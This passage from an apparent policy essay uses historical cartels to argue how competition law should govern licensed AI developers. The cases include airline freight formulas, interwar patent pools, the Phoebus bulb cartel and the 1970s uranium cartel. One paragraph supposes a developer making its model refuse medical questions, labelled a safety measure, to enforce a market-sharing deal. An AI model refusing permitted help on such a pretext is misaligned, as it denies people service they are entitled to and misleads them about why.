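A ban on exchanging current prices, customer lists and launch dates would need to cover billing formulas too. Airlines charge for light, bulky freight as if it weighed one kilogram for every 6,000 cubic centimetres. In the 2003 case, IATA wanted to change this to 5,000. A box of 60,000 cubic centimetres would then have counted as 12 kilograms instead of 10, and its sender would have paid 20% more at the same price per kilogram. AI licensees could similarly raise customers' bills without changing the price per token by agreeing on how to count tokens.

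This ban would probably block the most safety information. If one developer bans a person for trying to write malicious software, that person can open an account with another, and developers that may not discuss customers cannot warn each other. The regulator could keep a register of people banned for specified kinds of serious misuse. Licensees could check applicants against it one at a time but could not download it. The register would still miss someone who spreads an attack across several developers so that no single account looks suspicious. Developers could report launch dates only to the regulator, which would use them to schedule tests, but developers could not then plan joint tests of models they were about to release.

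Published statistics can also help a cartel. Combined totals were enough to help the European cartonboard cartel, and with only five licensees, each could subtract its own figure to get the total for the other four. Delaying publication would make the figures less useful to a cartel. But at the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that the leading models can complete roughly triples in six months, so a delay that long would make the figures nearly as much less useful for safety. It would be better to give the regulator current figures for each developer and publish only delayed totals.

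Finally, approval should expire on a fixed date unless the licensees show that they still need the agreement. The 1985 immunity failed as a temporary measure because it lasted as long as the review did, so IATA lost nothing by waiting. When the European Commission renewed its exemption for passenger fares in 2002, it limited the exemption to three years and required airlines to collect data on how many tickets they sold at IATA fares and how much those tickets mattered for interlining. AI licensees should collect similar evidence from the start, such as how many dangerous flaws developers fixed because another developer had reported them.

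The regulator should be able to amend an agreement, which the Board could not do, and to attach conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) lists conditions placed on airline alliances. One alliance had to file annual progress reports and, until 2008, could not coordinate fares for certain passengers between Atlanta or Cincinnati and Paris. Another had to give competitors four pairs of take-off and landing slots at London Heathrow for ten years. Most countries made an airline's licence depend on following IATA's fares, and the law should forbid states to do the same with agreements among licensed AI developers.

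With expiry dates, however, an approval could lapse during an emergency, and developers may not invest in a shared reporting system that could become unlawful in three years. The law could permanently require licensees to report serious incidents to the regulator and apply the expiry date only to what they tell one another. It could also allow a single 90-day extension when the regulator is late. If the evidence was still incomplete after that, licensees would have to stop sharing information, including some useful warnings.

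## Sharing technology without dividing markets: the patent cartels of 1919 to 1945

Licensed AI developers will want to share technology as well as hold meetings. One may have the best filter against requests for help with weapons, and another the best test for deception in a model. Chemical and electrical companies similarly traded inventions between the world wars, but their contracts often also divided the world market among them.

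Patents made dividing markets easy, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country, and so license it country by country. Suppose an American firm and a British firm both make paint, and each patents an improvement. Each gives the other an exclusive licence for the other's home market, and an exclusive licence can shut out even the inventor. Neither firm can then sell its own improved paint in the other's country. Both make better paint, but customers in each country have one fewer seller to choose from. If the contract also covers future inventions, it keeps each firm's newer products out of the other's market too, and the older products that the firm may still export soon become obsolete.

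### DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries

In 1897 DuPont and other American explosives makers openly divided the market for high explosives with British and German producers. The Americans took the United States and several Latin American countries, and the Europeans took most of the rest of the world. The companies cancelled this contract in 1906 because they recognised it was illegal. A year later they signed another, which exchanged patents and secret processes and kept much the same territories. Judge Ryan (1951), in *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries*, found that they had designed the second contract to divide the market as the first had. Each side also had to pay the other about half of any increase in its profits, so a company that took the other's customers kept only about half of what it gained.

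DuPont's lawyers objected to that contract too, and later versions left out the profit-sharing. In 1923 Harry McGowan, who later chaired Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), called the version then in force "a camouflage to cover all relationships between the two companies".

The 1929 agreement between DuPont and ICI ran for ten years and covered most of what they made, including plastics, paints, dyes and fertilisers. Each could demand an exclusive licence to the other's inventions in its own territory. DuPont's territory was the United States and most of Central America, and ICI's was the British Empire except Canada and Newfoundland. In most other countries, both could use the inventions. Each also had to share anything it invented or acquired during the ten years, and neither could sublicense an outside firm without the other's written consent.

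The written contract between ICI and DuPont required a company to leave the other's territory only where it had granted a licence. An earlier draft had no such limit, but a DuPont official explained that the change made little difference, because a company that kept licensing away its improvements would fall behind with its own products and have to withdraw anyway. By 1939 each had handed over nearly all its business in the other's territory. When ICI gave up coated textiles in Germany, France and Italy, it offered DuPont details of its customers, qualities and prices. DuPont had earlier stopped selling its artificial leather in England, partly because, according to its minutes, "we had been bad price cutters", so English customers lost a seller that had been keeping prices down.

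The companies said they had wanted each other's technology, and that nobody would share an invention a rival could use against them. Ryan replied that they could have exchanged technology without dividing territory. Their argument also failed to explain why, until 1934, a company that licensed an invention to the other could not itself use that invention in the other's territory. When the companies dropped that rule on legal advice, an ICI official called the change "more of a theoretical than a practical one".

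### General Electric and Krupp

Tungsten carbide, bound with cobalt, makes tools hard enough to cut steel at high speed. The German company Krupp held the main patents and exported the material to America, while General Electric (GE) had developed improved ways of making it. In April 1928 Krupp's American lawyers reported "a fair chance that by pooling the patents competition could be discouraged", according to Judge Knox in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1948).

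Under the contract signed that November, Krupp assigned GE its present and future American patents on the material. GE would set the price in the United States, and both Krupp and GE's other licensees had to follow it. In August Krupp had quoted an American dealer about 10 cents a gram. GE's first price was $1 a gram. The material cost between 6 and 12 cents a gram to make, so customers paid at least eight times the production cost. The royalty was only about 1 cent a gram, or 1% of the price, so a regulator that checked only whether the royalty was reasonable would have missed the harm to customers.

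GE's subsidiary Carboloy licensed five other manufacturers, which had to follow its price manual, open their books to inspection and give it rights to their future patents. One newcomer's titanium carbide made light cuts in steel better than Carboloy's own product, and Carboloy confined that company to materials containing at least 16% titanium or related metals. It confined another to materials with at least 17% tantalum, and limited a third to the greater of 5% of American output or 750 pounds a year. The manufacturers also set up a Cemented Carbide Supervision Bureau, which could fine a member up to the full value of any order it sold too cheaply. The bureau also fined Carboloy, which broke the rules more than once.

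The main threat came from Morris Simons, a dealer in Krupp's carbide who often undercut the manual's prices. In 1936 Krupp agreed to stop exporting to the United States and Canada, and GE agreed not to export from either country. Carboloy then bought out Krupp's two American dealers, paying Simons close to $1 million and the other about $300,000.

GE filed its first infringement suit in 1930, but it settled, dropped or delayed its cases, and no court ruled on the patents until 1940, when one in Michigan held them invalid. A newcomer that could have afforded to fight in court might have opened the market years earlier. The government brought criminal charges in 1941, and Judge Knox found GE guilty in 1948. He ruled that the price-fixing scheme would have been illegal even if the patents had been valid.

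### Standard Oil and IG Farben

IG Farben, the largest German chemical company, had a process that used hydrogen under high pressure to make oil from coal. Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted it mainly to get more gasoline from petroleum. In 1929 Standard paid for the rights outside Germany with stock worth $35 million, according to the blog IPBiz (2005). A new company, owned 80% by Standard and 20% by IG, would hold those rights.

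Standard and IG divided industries as well as countries. Standard recognised IG's priority in chemicals worldwide, and IG deferred to Standard in oil everywhere except Germany, according to Nuremberg trial records at the Mazal Library. In 1930 they set up Jasco, a company they owned equally, to develop processes that fell between the two industries, including IG's synthetic rubber, buna.

The partners also had to share their technical work on hydrogenation. This became awkward when the US Army Air Corps wanted a lead over other countries in 100-octane aviation fuel. According to a Standard memo quoted in *Cartels* (Berge, 1946), if Standard withheld reports from its partners or closed its plants to their visitors, it would break its agreements and attract spies. The memo suggested delaying commercial production for as long as possible. AI licensees with an unlimited duty to share could face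 the same conflict if a government asked them to keep a discovery secret.

When war broke out in September 1939, the partners met in The Hague and redivided Jasco's rights by territory. Standard's side took the United States and the countries at war with Germany, and IG took the rest. Judge Clark (1947), in *Standard Oil Co. v. Clark*, upheld a finding that this division was a sham to protect IG's property from seizure, and that the partners meant to return to the old arrangement after the war. On March 25, 1942, the US government seized the property, and Standard accepted a court order that declared the agreements unlawful and opened many of the patents to anyone who wanted a licence.

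### Did the agreement delay American rubber?

By then Japan was capturing the Asian plantations that supplied most of America's rubber. According to the Mazal Library, prosecutors at Nuremberg later charged that IG had used its agreements to delay American production of buna until 1940, while making enough in Germany for the German army. Berge, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division and was campaigning against cartels, said that IG had learned from American technicians while sharing nothing important of its own.

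The contracts support part of this charge. Clark noted that until the Hague meeting Jasco had little more than a right to experiment with buna, so IG still controlled whether anyone could produce it in America.

But natural rubber was much cheaper before the war, so American companies had little commercial reason to build large plants. The US government did not order a large programme until after Pearl Harbor. American factories then made more than 700,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1944, most of it a version of buna, so they had not lacked the necessary knowledge for long. Some of that knowledge had come from the exchange with IG. According to the Mazal Library, the Nuremberg judges were unconvinced that the contracts were criminal and observed that large companies everywhere made similar ones. Their view settles a legal question, but not whether the contracts caused delay. The agreement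 probably discouraged early production, but cheap natural rubber and the government's late start seem to have mattered more.

### Limits on use and quality

Dividing a technology by use can be as profitable as dividing it by country. The chemical companies DuPont and Rohm & Haas controlled methyl methacrylate, a plastic suitable for both aircraft windshields and false teeth. Berge reported that industrial buyers paid 85 cents a pound and dental buyers paid $45 for the same material, about 53 times as much. Dental suppliers began buying the industrial grade. One company in the group suggested adding a trace of arsenic or lead to it so that food and drug regulators would keep it out of dentures. Rohm & Haas promised to look into this, but nobody carried it out.

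An AI developer could achieve the same result by, for example, making a model refuse medical questions and calling the refusals a safety measure. If the developer had agreed to leave hospitals to a rival, the refusals would enforce that agreement.

Dividing technology by use also discourages research. The head of Bell Laboratories warned that if AT&T signed one such agreement, researchers would have little reason to pursue promising ideas outside the telephone business, because the company would already have sold the results.

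The Phoebus cartel of light-bulb makers, founded in 1924, limited quality directly. It set the life of an ordinary household bulb at 1,000 hours, although many had lasted longer. It tested members' bulbs and fined members whose bulbs strayed too far from the standard. The limit had a technical argument in its favor, since a longer-lasting bulb generally gives less light for the same electricity, but the fines kept members from offering customers the choice. A common standard for AI safety should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it.

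### The courts turn to compulsory licensing

American courts increasingly ordered companies to license their patents, because a fine would not have helped a newcomer that still could not use them. In a 1947 case on titanium pigments, the Supreme Court agreed that a patent agreement had given DuPont and National Lead "domination and control", according to FindLaw. It upheld an order requiring them to license their patents at a reasonable royalty. In the ICI case, Ryan (1952) wrote that the final order should end the agreement, prevent its revival and restore competition in American imports and exports.

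An American order could not do all this alone. Part of it concerned British nylon patents that ICI had promised to license to another company, and an English court forbade ICI to comply. An international licensing regime could avoid this problem if every participating state agreed in advance to enforce such orders. The order was also hard to supervise. ICI signed new patent agreements in 1953, and the government did not challenge them until almost thirteen years later, when they had only two years left to run, as Ryan noted.

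Companies could also break the law by pooling patents at home. *Regulation of Business*, a law review note, describes a 1955 case about an inventor who owned three major machine-tool patents. He and the manufacturers he had licensed formed a company with equal shares, and he transferred his patents to it. Each owner had to hand over any later improvements and keep to its own field of use. The court held that the arrangement illegally restrained trade.

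### What compulsory licensing did to invention

Critics of compulsory licensing usually object that companies will invent less if they have to share the results. The best evidence on this question comes from patents that the United States seized from German owners during the First World War. The government took 4,706 patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms on equal, non-exclusive terms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*.

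In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. They compared changes in American invention after the licensing between affected fields and similar unaffected ones, and estimated that licensing increased invention by 20%. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, found that invention also rose in Germany, by 28%, in the fields with licensing, so American firms' gains do not appear to have come at the expense of German inventors. They thought 28% might be an underestimate because those fields had been weaker to begin with. New American competition may have pushed German firms to invent more.

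A 1956 antitrust settlement with the US government required the Bell telephone system to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and counted how often later patents cited each group, as a measure of how many inventors were building on it. An earlier version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) put the increase in citations to Bell's patents at 17%, mostly from young and small companies.

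The lasting gain came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell still ran most of the telephone network and bought equipment from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with free access to the patents still had few customers. Free access to safety methods would likewise do little for an AI developer that could not get chips or a licence.

These were also one-off orders covering inventions that already existed. A permanent duty to share future inventions might discourage research in a way the studies could not detect. It would therefore be safer to keep AI pools voluntary and make licensing compulsory only for methods the regulator requires everyone to use, or as a penalty for breaking competition law.

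### Clauses for an AI pool

AI developers keep much of their technology secret rather than patenting it, but a contract to share secret code can contain the same restrictions. One licensee could give another its monitoring software on condition that the other stays out of Europe. The following clauses would prevent that and the other abuses described above.

| Subject | What the patent cartels agreed | Clause for an AI pool |
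|---|---|---|
| Admission | Once the contract that GE and Krupp signed in 1936 took effect, Carboloy needed Krupp's consent to license another manufacturer. | Any developer may use the pool's methods on the same terms as members. No member may veto an applicant. |
| Territory | DuPont and ICI each had exclusive territories. | All licences are non-exclusive and apply in every participating state. |
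| Improvements | Carboloy's licensees had to give it rights to their future patents. | Users own their improvements. If the pool requires them to share a safety fix, every user receives it. |
| Field of use | Carboloy confined one licensee to materials with at least 16% titanium or related metals. | Users may apply a method to any lawful product. |
| Price and output | Carboloy set prices and gave one licensee a quota. | The pool may charge for its methods but may not set terms for the sale of AI services. |
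| Outside licences | Fansteel, one of Carboloy's licensees, needed its consent to license others. | Members may license their own methods to anyone, inside or outside the pool. |

The admission clause matters most when the regulator requires a particular method, because a developer that can't obtain the method can't get a licence. Equal terms should mean a fee proportional to each developer's budget, like the testing levy described earlier, rather than a flat sum.

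Newcomers also need practical help. The 1907 explosives contract required each company to send experienced chemists and engineers to the other, at the recipient's expense, because written descriptions of secret processes were not enough. An AI pool should similarly supply working code, documentation and some of its engineers' time.

The clause on improvements goes further than American law. Knox noted that the Supreme Court, in a case between two fairly small companies, had refused to outlaw every duty to hand back improvements. He condemned the practice when companies that dominated their industry used it on GE's scale. AI licensees would probably be closer to GE, and a newcomer will have little reason to improve a shared method if only its largest rivals benefit.

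These clauses suit filters, incident-detection software and other safety tools. A cheaper way to train models is different, because its main value is commercial. If only the licensees shared it, they would all stay ahead of outsiders, and none would gain much by inventing the next one. If everyone could use it, capabilities would advance faster, which many supporters of licensing want to avoid. The pool should exclude such techniques. Some techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, improve both safety and sales. The pool should accept these only on fully open terms.

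### Techniques too dangerous to share

Some safety methods are dangerous in the wrong hands. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain useful instructions, and a tool that finds ways around safeguards can help an attacker. A duty to license such methods to any developer would make theft more likely. Licensees could therefore argue for sharing them only among themselves, and sometimes they would be right to limit access.

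But they would also have an interest in calling valuable methods dangerous, so the regulator should decide. The law could provide an exception along these lines:

> The regulator may restrict a pooled method if wider access would materially help someone cause mass casualties, carry out a major cyberattack or remove a frontier model from human control. The restriction may cover only the dangerous part of the method. Any developer that meets the security conditions set for members must receive access on equal terms. The restriction ends after twelve months unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

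A new developer may not be able to afford those security conditions. The regulator could run a restricted test on the newcomer's model and report the result without sharing the test. The newcomer could then qualify for a licence, but it would learn less than members that could study the method directly. Where developers might train their models to pass a test, an independent evaluator should keep the questions from members too.

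A government might also use the exception to exclude a foreign competitor. An excluded developer should be able to appeal to a panel that is drawn from several participating states and can see the secret evidence. Some states will refuse to show such evidence to foreigners, and the pool would then have to do without the method or share it only within one country. If it is shared within one country, the regulator should let the licensees there use it for safety work but not to improve the products they sell.

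## What happened when states ran a cartel: uranium in the 1970s

Governments helped run the uranium cartel of 1972 to about 1975, whereas private companies ran the patent cartels. Canada, France, Australia and South Africa all took part in fixing prices and dividing up sales. When American customers sued, most of these governments, and Britain's, protected their producers from the American courts.

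### Why the producers met

Mines sell uranium as yellowcake, a crude oxide. Most power companies must get it enriched before a reactor can use it. The US government was the first big customer. By Nuclear Engineering International's figures, the US Atomic Energy Commission bought 64% of Canada's early output and 70% of the Western total. Yellowcake cost about $11 a pound in the 1950s, according to *Time, Uranium and Legislative Process* (1978).

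The United States then stopped buying and closed its market. In 1959 it told Canada it would not use its options to buy more uranium. Most Western reactors relied on American enrichment plants, and from 1966 the United States refused to process foreign uranium there for American reactors. This shut foreign mines out of about 70% of the non-communist market, according to a Canadian government paper printed in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *International Uranium Supply and Demand* (1977). The United States also sold uranium abroad from its stockpile, at a price that kept foreign mines from getting more than about $6 a pound. American companies, protected from foreign competition at home, competed hard for the remaining customers.

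By the early 1970s yellowcake was selling outside the United States for about $5.50. Canada had spent more than $100 million on stockpiling to keep its mines open. It asked the countries that bought uranium for help in 1970 and 1971, got none, and turned to the other producing countries. This is Canada's account, and it makes Canada look blameless, but George White, an American uranium broker, agreed that prices had been ruinous and told the subcommittee that about fifteen uranium mills had closed.

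Officials and producers met in Paris in February 1972. Newspapers reported within days that four governments were discussing the uranium market (Rothwell 1980, *Market Coordination by the Uranium Oxide Industry*), but few people outside the industry knew what the producers later agreed.

### Quotas and arranged bids

By June the producers had divided future sales among five groups. Four were national, and the fifth was the British mining company Rio Tinto Zinc (RTZ), which had mines in several countries.

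| Group | Share of sales, 1972–77 | Share of sales, 1978–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33.5% | 23.2% |
| South Africa | 23.75% | 19.3% |
| France | 21.75% | 19.3% |
| Australia | 17% | 24.4% |
| RTZ | 4% | 13.8% |

The quotas did not cover the United States or the four members' home markets. Australia's share rose because the country had found huge deposits that would come into production late in the decade. Its companies knew that the cartel would probably collapse without them, and they used this in bargaining.

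For each tender, a secretary in Paris picked a leader and a runner-up, trying to fill all the quotas at about the same rate. If a German power company wanted uranium delivered in 1975, for example, the leader could bid the first price list's minimum of $6.45 a pound, while the runner-up had to bid at least $6.53 and everyone else at least $6.60. The customer received several bids and had no obvious reason to suspect collusion. Louis Mazel, who handled uranium for RTZ, told a colleague that the company would still have to pursue business it had very little chance of getting. By July 1972 Canada had filled 55% of its first quota and France only 6%, so Mazel hoped the French would win a contract in Sweden.

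Penalties for breaches were modest. When RTZ needed to sell 200 tons below the minimum price to avoid offending a Japanese customer, the others agreed but deducted 5% of the tonnage from its quota as a penalty. This resembles the compensation schemes that Levenstein and Suslow found in the more durable private cartels.

The members also wanted to weaken middlemen, above all the American company Westinghouse, which sold reactors and often promised to supply the fuel too. A middleman had to pay 15 cents a pound more than the minimum price for Japan and reveal who would use the uranium, so that a member could approach that customer directly. In November 1973 the members agreed that "nobody would enter into serious discussions with Westinghouse" without first consulting the others.

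New mines were a bigger long-term danger. In August 1972 the chairman of one Australian company wrote to two ministers on behalf of the country's producers. He suggested that the government limit export permits for known deposits to six named companies and stop issuing exploration licences in the Northern Territory. In one letter he added that slower exploration would be more systematic. That may have been true, but in the same letter he complained that new discoveries would take sales from the existing companies. An incumbent AI developer could make a similar case for a pause in licensing, and a regulator might find it hard to tell how much of the case was about safety.

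### What each government did

Canada went furthest. It approved its producers' participation in the cartel and in some cases specifically asked them to join. From August 1972 it also told its nuclear regulator to block any export priced below the cartel's minimum, so a Canadian company that undercut the others would have lost the sale.

Australia's government briefed its companies on the first Paris talks and asked them to organise themselves. According to the companies, it wanted an arrangement that would keep prices reasonable. A minister came to lunch at one of their meetings in Sydney and gave a speech that a guest called friendly and encouraging. In France the state was practically a member, since its atomic energy agency took part and one of the agency's officials served as the cartel's secretary. South Africa sent officials to the early talks, while a joint sales company called Nufcor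 represented its mines. White, who knew the industry well, was unsure whether Nufcor was a government body or a private company.

Britain had no quota of its own, and its government's main contribution came later, in the courts.

Everyone tried to keep the agreement secret. The members called themselves the Uranium Marketing Research Organisation, and Mazel wrote that outsiders should think the meetings were about exchanging marketing information. He also told the RTZ group's Australian subsidiary that no "Producers' Agreement" existed, although by then the members had a price list, quotas and a budget.

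### From $6 to $41

The price of yellowcake in the United States rose from about $6 a pound in early 1973 to about $41 in late 1976, and the cartel's minimum prices lagged far behind.

| Year | Cartel's minimum for delivery that year, as set in October 1973 | US price for immediate delivery at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $6.70 | just under $7 |
| 1974 | $7.20 | about $15 |
| 1975 | $7.70 | about $35 |
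| 1976 | $8.20 | about $41 |

The members later raised the 1974 figure to about $8.20, but the market price had already passed it. White said the cartel's prices always lagged the market because the members took so long to agree. The South Africans alone needed a month to consult their mines. By 1976, he said, members were telling European customers that uranium was really worth $30, when it cost $41.

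White gave several other causes. The first was the oil shock of October 1973, which made nuclear power look cheap. That month the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, asked for offers on 86 million pounds of uranium, and two American producers quoted $12 to $16 a pound. The second was a change in American enrichment contracts, which now fixed years in advance how much uranium customers had to deliver and when, so customers who might have waited had to buy at once.

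The third was Westinghouse, which had promised its customers uranium it did not own, expecting to buy it later at a low price. While it waited, its customers had no need to buy from the mines, so prices stayed low and mines closed. When Westinghouse and its customers had to find the uranium, less was available. Gulf Oil, whose Canadian subsidiary belonged to the cartel, also blamed Westinghouse for much of the rise, according to TIME's *Energy*. Gulf was defending itself in court, but the dates support its claim. The largest jump in the table, about $20, came in 1975, when the cartel was breaking up and Westinghouse could no longer put off finding the uranium.

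White, too, had a financial interest, since producers subscribed to his market reports. He also estimated that rising costs alone would have brought the price to around $30, and admitted that he was not very proud of the analysis.

Leonard Ross, a California utilities commissioner, doubted that mining companies and senior officials would travel around the world to rig bids for so little gain. He pointed out that many American contracts followed the world price, so a cartel that sold nothing in the United States could still raise prices there. The minimum prices may also understate the cartel's effect, because the quotas could restrict supply, and for deliveries after 1978 the members refused to offer any effective ceiling below the world price. By refusing to deal with Westinghouse, they may have made its shortage worse.

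The best evidence that the cartel raised prices at all comes from its first months. Mazel reported in March 1972, before the quotas were final, that all current offers were about $1 higher than six months earlier, and warned that one price cut would bring them down again. The cartel probably caused roughly that first $1 increase, but only a small part of the next $34. Rothwell warned that many conclusions about the collusion were speculative because governments had kept so much of the evidence secret.

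### The default, the leak and the lawsuits

In September 1975 Westinghouse announced that it would not honour many of its uranium contracts. It was some 65 million pounds short. *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* mentions power companies that paid close to $40 a pound when they thought they had valid contracts with Westinghouse at $8. A loss of $32 on each of 65 million pounds comes to about $2 billion, roughly what the customers demanded when they sued.

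Westinghouse needed someone else to blame, and a leak in August 1976 helped. Someone sent papers from Mary Kathleen Uranium, RTZ's Australian affiliate, to the Australian branch of the environmental group Friends of the Earth. A member carried copies to a former colleague at the California Energy Commission, who gave them to the US Justice Department and the press. The timing suited Westinghouse so well that some people suspected it of arranging the leak, but nobody at the House hearing offered any evidence of that.

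In October 1976 Westinghouse sued 29 uranium producers for fixing prices. It alleged that American producers had joined the plot by agreeing not to oppose an end to the import ban, in return for foreign producers' promise not to undercut them. The official who received the leaked papers said they contained nothing to support this charge. TVA later brought a similar suit.

Nine foreign defendants, including RTZ, never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against them in January 1979. This made them liable without a trial, but Westinghouse still had to find assets to collect. Within hours of learning that the court had frozen large transfers, RTZ told its subsidiaries to move as much money as possible from American banks to Canada, according to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980). One American subsidiary, Atlas Alloys, sent its Canadian parent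 about $3.2 million. The court's order covered only transfers above $10,000, so by the spring Atlas had also written 481 cheques for slightly less, worth $3.9 million in all.

The governments of Australia, Canada, South Africa and Britain asked the appeals court to reconsider whether American courts had jurisdiction over the case. The judges upheld the default judgment and called it shocking that governments had "subserviently" argued the case of companies that would not argue it themselves.

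### How governments blocked the evidence

Canada acted first, in September 1976, with a regulation that banned anyone from sending abroad information about uranium marketing between 1972 and 1975. The rule was so broad that a Canadian could go to jail just for talking about the cartel, according to Gray's *You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel*. The same year, Australia passed a law that let its government forbid the release of evidence to foreign courts.

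Britain at first relied on its judges. Westinghouse asked the English courts to make RTZ and several of its executives testify. The executives refused because their answers might incriminate them in America. The US government then promised them immunity, but this showed that American prosecutors wanted the evidence for a criminal investigation, and the British government objected that this violated its sovereignty. The House of Lords rejected Westinghouse's request in *Rio Tinto Zinc Corporation v Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1977).

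Britain then passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid British companies to obey foreign orders that threaten the country's trade. The Act also bars British courts from enforcing foreign awards of triple damages, and a British company that has paid one can usually sue to recover everything above the plaintiff's actual loss. The government used the Act again in 1983, after the liquidator of Freddie Laker's airline sued British and other airlines in America. The House of Lords (1984) let the government's order stand but also let the American suit go ahead.

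The secrecy could hurt the companies too. Gulf asked for documents from Canada, presumably to show that the Canadian government had pressed Gulf's subsidiary to take part in the cartel. The Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gulf Canada Ltd* (1980) because disclosure would have gone against government policy. In the American case, *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*, ten companies cited foreign secrecy laws when they refused to hand over documents, according to Yingling.

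The criminal investigation achieved little. The grand jury finished in May 1978 without indicting anyone. Prosecutors charged only Gulf, with a misdemeanour, and Gulf did not contest the charge and paid a $40,000 fine. Westinghouse lost its argument that the cartel excused it from its contracts, and settled with its customers for hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it in fuel, equipment and services. Most of the producers eventually settled with Westinghouse too. Multinational Monitor's *Westinghouse Suit* (1981) reported that by April 1981, 24 of the original 29 defendants had settled or had the claims against them dropped. As a result, the court never held a full trial on the cartel's effect on prices.

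### Could excluded AI developers do the same?

The American import ban gave producers in four countries the same problem and a shared grievance, though it did not force them to form a cartel. An AI licensing regime could have the same effect, whether through an import ban like Trager and colleagues' or through an agency of US allies that left out China. The excluded developers would have to compete for customers in the rest of the world, perhaps against American licensees with secure profits at home. The excluded developers' governments might well help them divide up those customers. The regime could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions under which an excluded state's developers can enter, and by applying its competition rules to licensees' sales both inside and outside the participating states.

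A licensing treaty should also settle in advance how competition authorities will get evidence. States could promise not to use secrecy laws to protect licensees from competition cases, and each licensee could agree, as a condition of its licence, to give its records to the competition authorities of every participating state. A government that cared enough could still break its promise, but it would be breaking a treaty, whereas Canada and Britain could say they were defending their sovereignty.

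Even with the evidence, a customer who wins in court may be unable to collect damages. Large American developers have offices, customers and often data centres in many countries, so a foreign judgment could hurt them. But a Chinese developer that mainly publishes its models' weights may own almost nothing in the United States or Europe. To cover such judgments, licensees could post a bond in each large market where they sell, in proportion to their revenue there.

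A software company could easily repeat Westinghouse's mistake by selling a three-year AI service at a fixed price while buying access to the underlying model month by month. Like Westinghouse, it would be promising something it doesn't own. Licensees that wanted to deal directly with its customers could charge it more for access, as the uranium producers did with middlemen, until losses on its fixed-price contracts ruined it.

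An AI cartel would find it harder to set prices years ahead. One producer's yellowcake is much like another's, so in 1972 the uranium cartel's members could set prices for 1978. AI models change too fast for that, so the members of an AI cartel would more likely divide customers or computing power. Stockpiles would protect customers less than they did with uranium, which keeps for decades. Power companies could build up stocks of it, and the US government could hold prices down by selling its own. Computing time can't be stored, and although a customer can keep a downloaded open model, that model offers less protection each month as newer ones improve.

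National security matters in both industries, and it could hinder a cartel or help hide one. Governments that see AI as a military asset may not trust one another enough to divide up sales the way Canada and South Africa did. But they would also have more reason than Canada had to keep a developer's records secret, and a judge would have more trouble telling whether the secrecy protected the country or a cartel.

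## Keeping state-backed licensees answerable to competition law

Suppose an American hospital group sues five AI licensees for fixing prices. Two are American, two are Canadian, and the French government owns the fifth. At a meeting of the international licensing body, the five agreed to charge at least $10 per million tokens for their best models. Under competition, the price would have been $6. Canada had ordered its two companies to agree with their rivals on a price of at least $8 and threatened heavy fines if they refused. France had only encouraged the agreement. American officials knew about it and did nothing.

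The hospital group bought two trillion tokens, so it overpaid by $8 million, which an American court would triple to $24 million. Any one member of a cartel normally owes the whole sum, so the group could recover all of it from a single defendant that has no defence. Federal law generally awards damages only to direct buyers. The group bought directly from the licensees, but a clinic that used the same models through a software company would have to rely on the laws of those states that let indirect buyers recover damages.

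### The state-owned developer's immunity

A court must decide the French company's sovereign immunity defence first, because it has no power to hear a claim against an immune defendant. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from civil suits unless an exception applies, and a company shares this protection if the state directly owns most of its shares. If France held the developer through another state company, the developer probably wouldn't qualify.

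The most important exception here is for commercial activity, which courts identify by the nature of an act, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina had defaulted on bonds that it issued to stabilise its currency. The Supreme Court let the bondholders sue because private companies issue bonds too. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* post on the OPEC oil cartel explains that even a contract to buy bullets for an army is commercial under this test. Selling tokens to a hospital is clearly commercial too. In guidelines from January 2017, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also concluded that state-owned companies have no immunity for most of what they do in the marketplace. The French company would almost certainly lose if it claimed immunity.

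A state that limited how much computing power its developer could sell would have a better claim to immunity. In 1979 a trial judge found the OPEC countries immune because they were setting terms for removing oil from their own territory, which is a government function. TLB doubts that this reasoning survived *Weltover*, since private companies can limit production too. But a private company cannot issue licences, so a state would probably be immune when it acted as the regulator, even if it also owned one of the licensees.

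### Whether American law reaches the agreement

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) that the Sherman Act covers conduct abroad that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 excludes export trade and trade between foreign countries from the Sherman Act, unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce and the claim arises from that effect. Import trade stays under the ordinary rules.

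The hospital group should pass this test easily. The Canadian and French companies sold to a customer in the United States, so their sales were either imports or, if they used American data centres, arguably domestic trade. An agreement on worldwide prices counts even if it never mentions the United States.

A hospital in Brazil that paid the same $10 would probably lose a suit under American law. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran*, a 2004 case about a vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court held that foreign buyers cannot use American law to recover losses that are independent of the cartel's effects in America. The Justice Department could still prosecute the same agreement, because prosecutors do not have to show that the government itself suffered a loss.

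Licensees that colluded only in foreign markets could still be subject to American law. In one of the guidelines' examples, two foreign mining companies agree to cut their sales outside the United States. The price abroad rises, an American producer starts exporting, and the American price rises too. The Sherman Act would cover that agreement. The same effect could occur quickly in AI, because a data centre in Virginia can switch from American customers to foreign ones without shipping anything.

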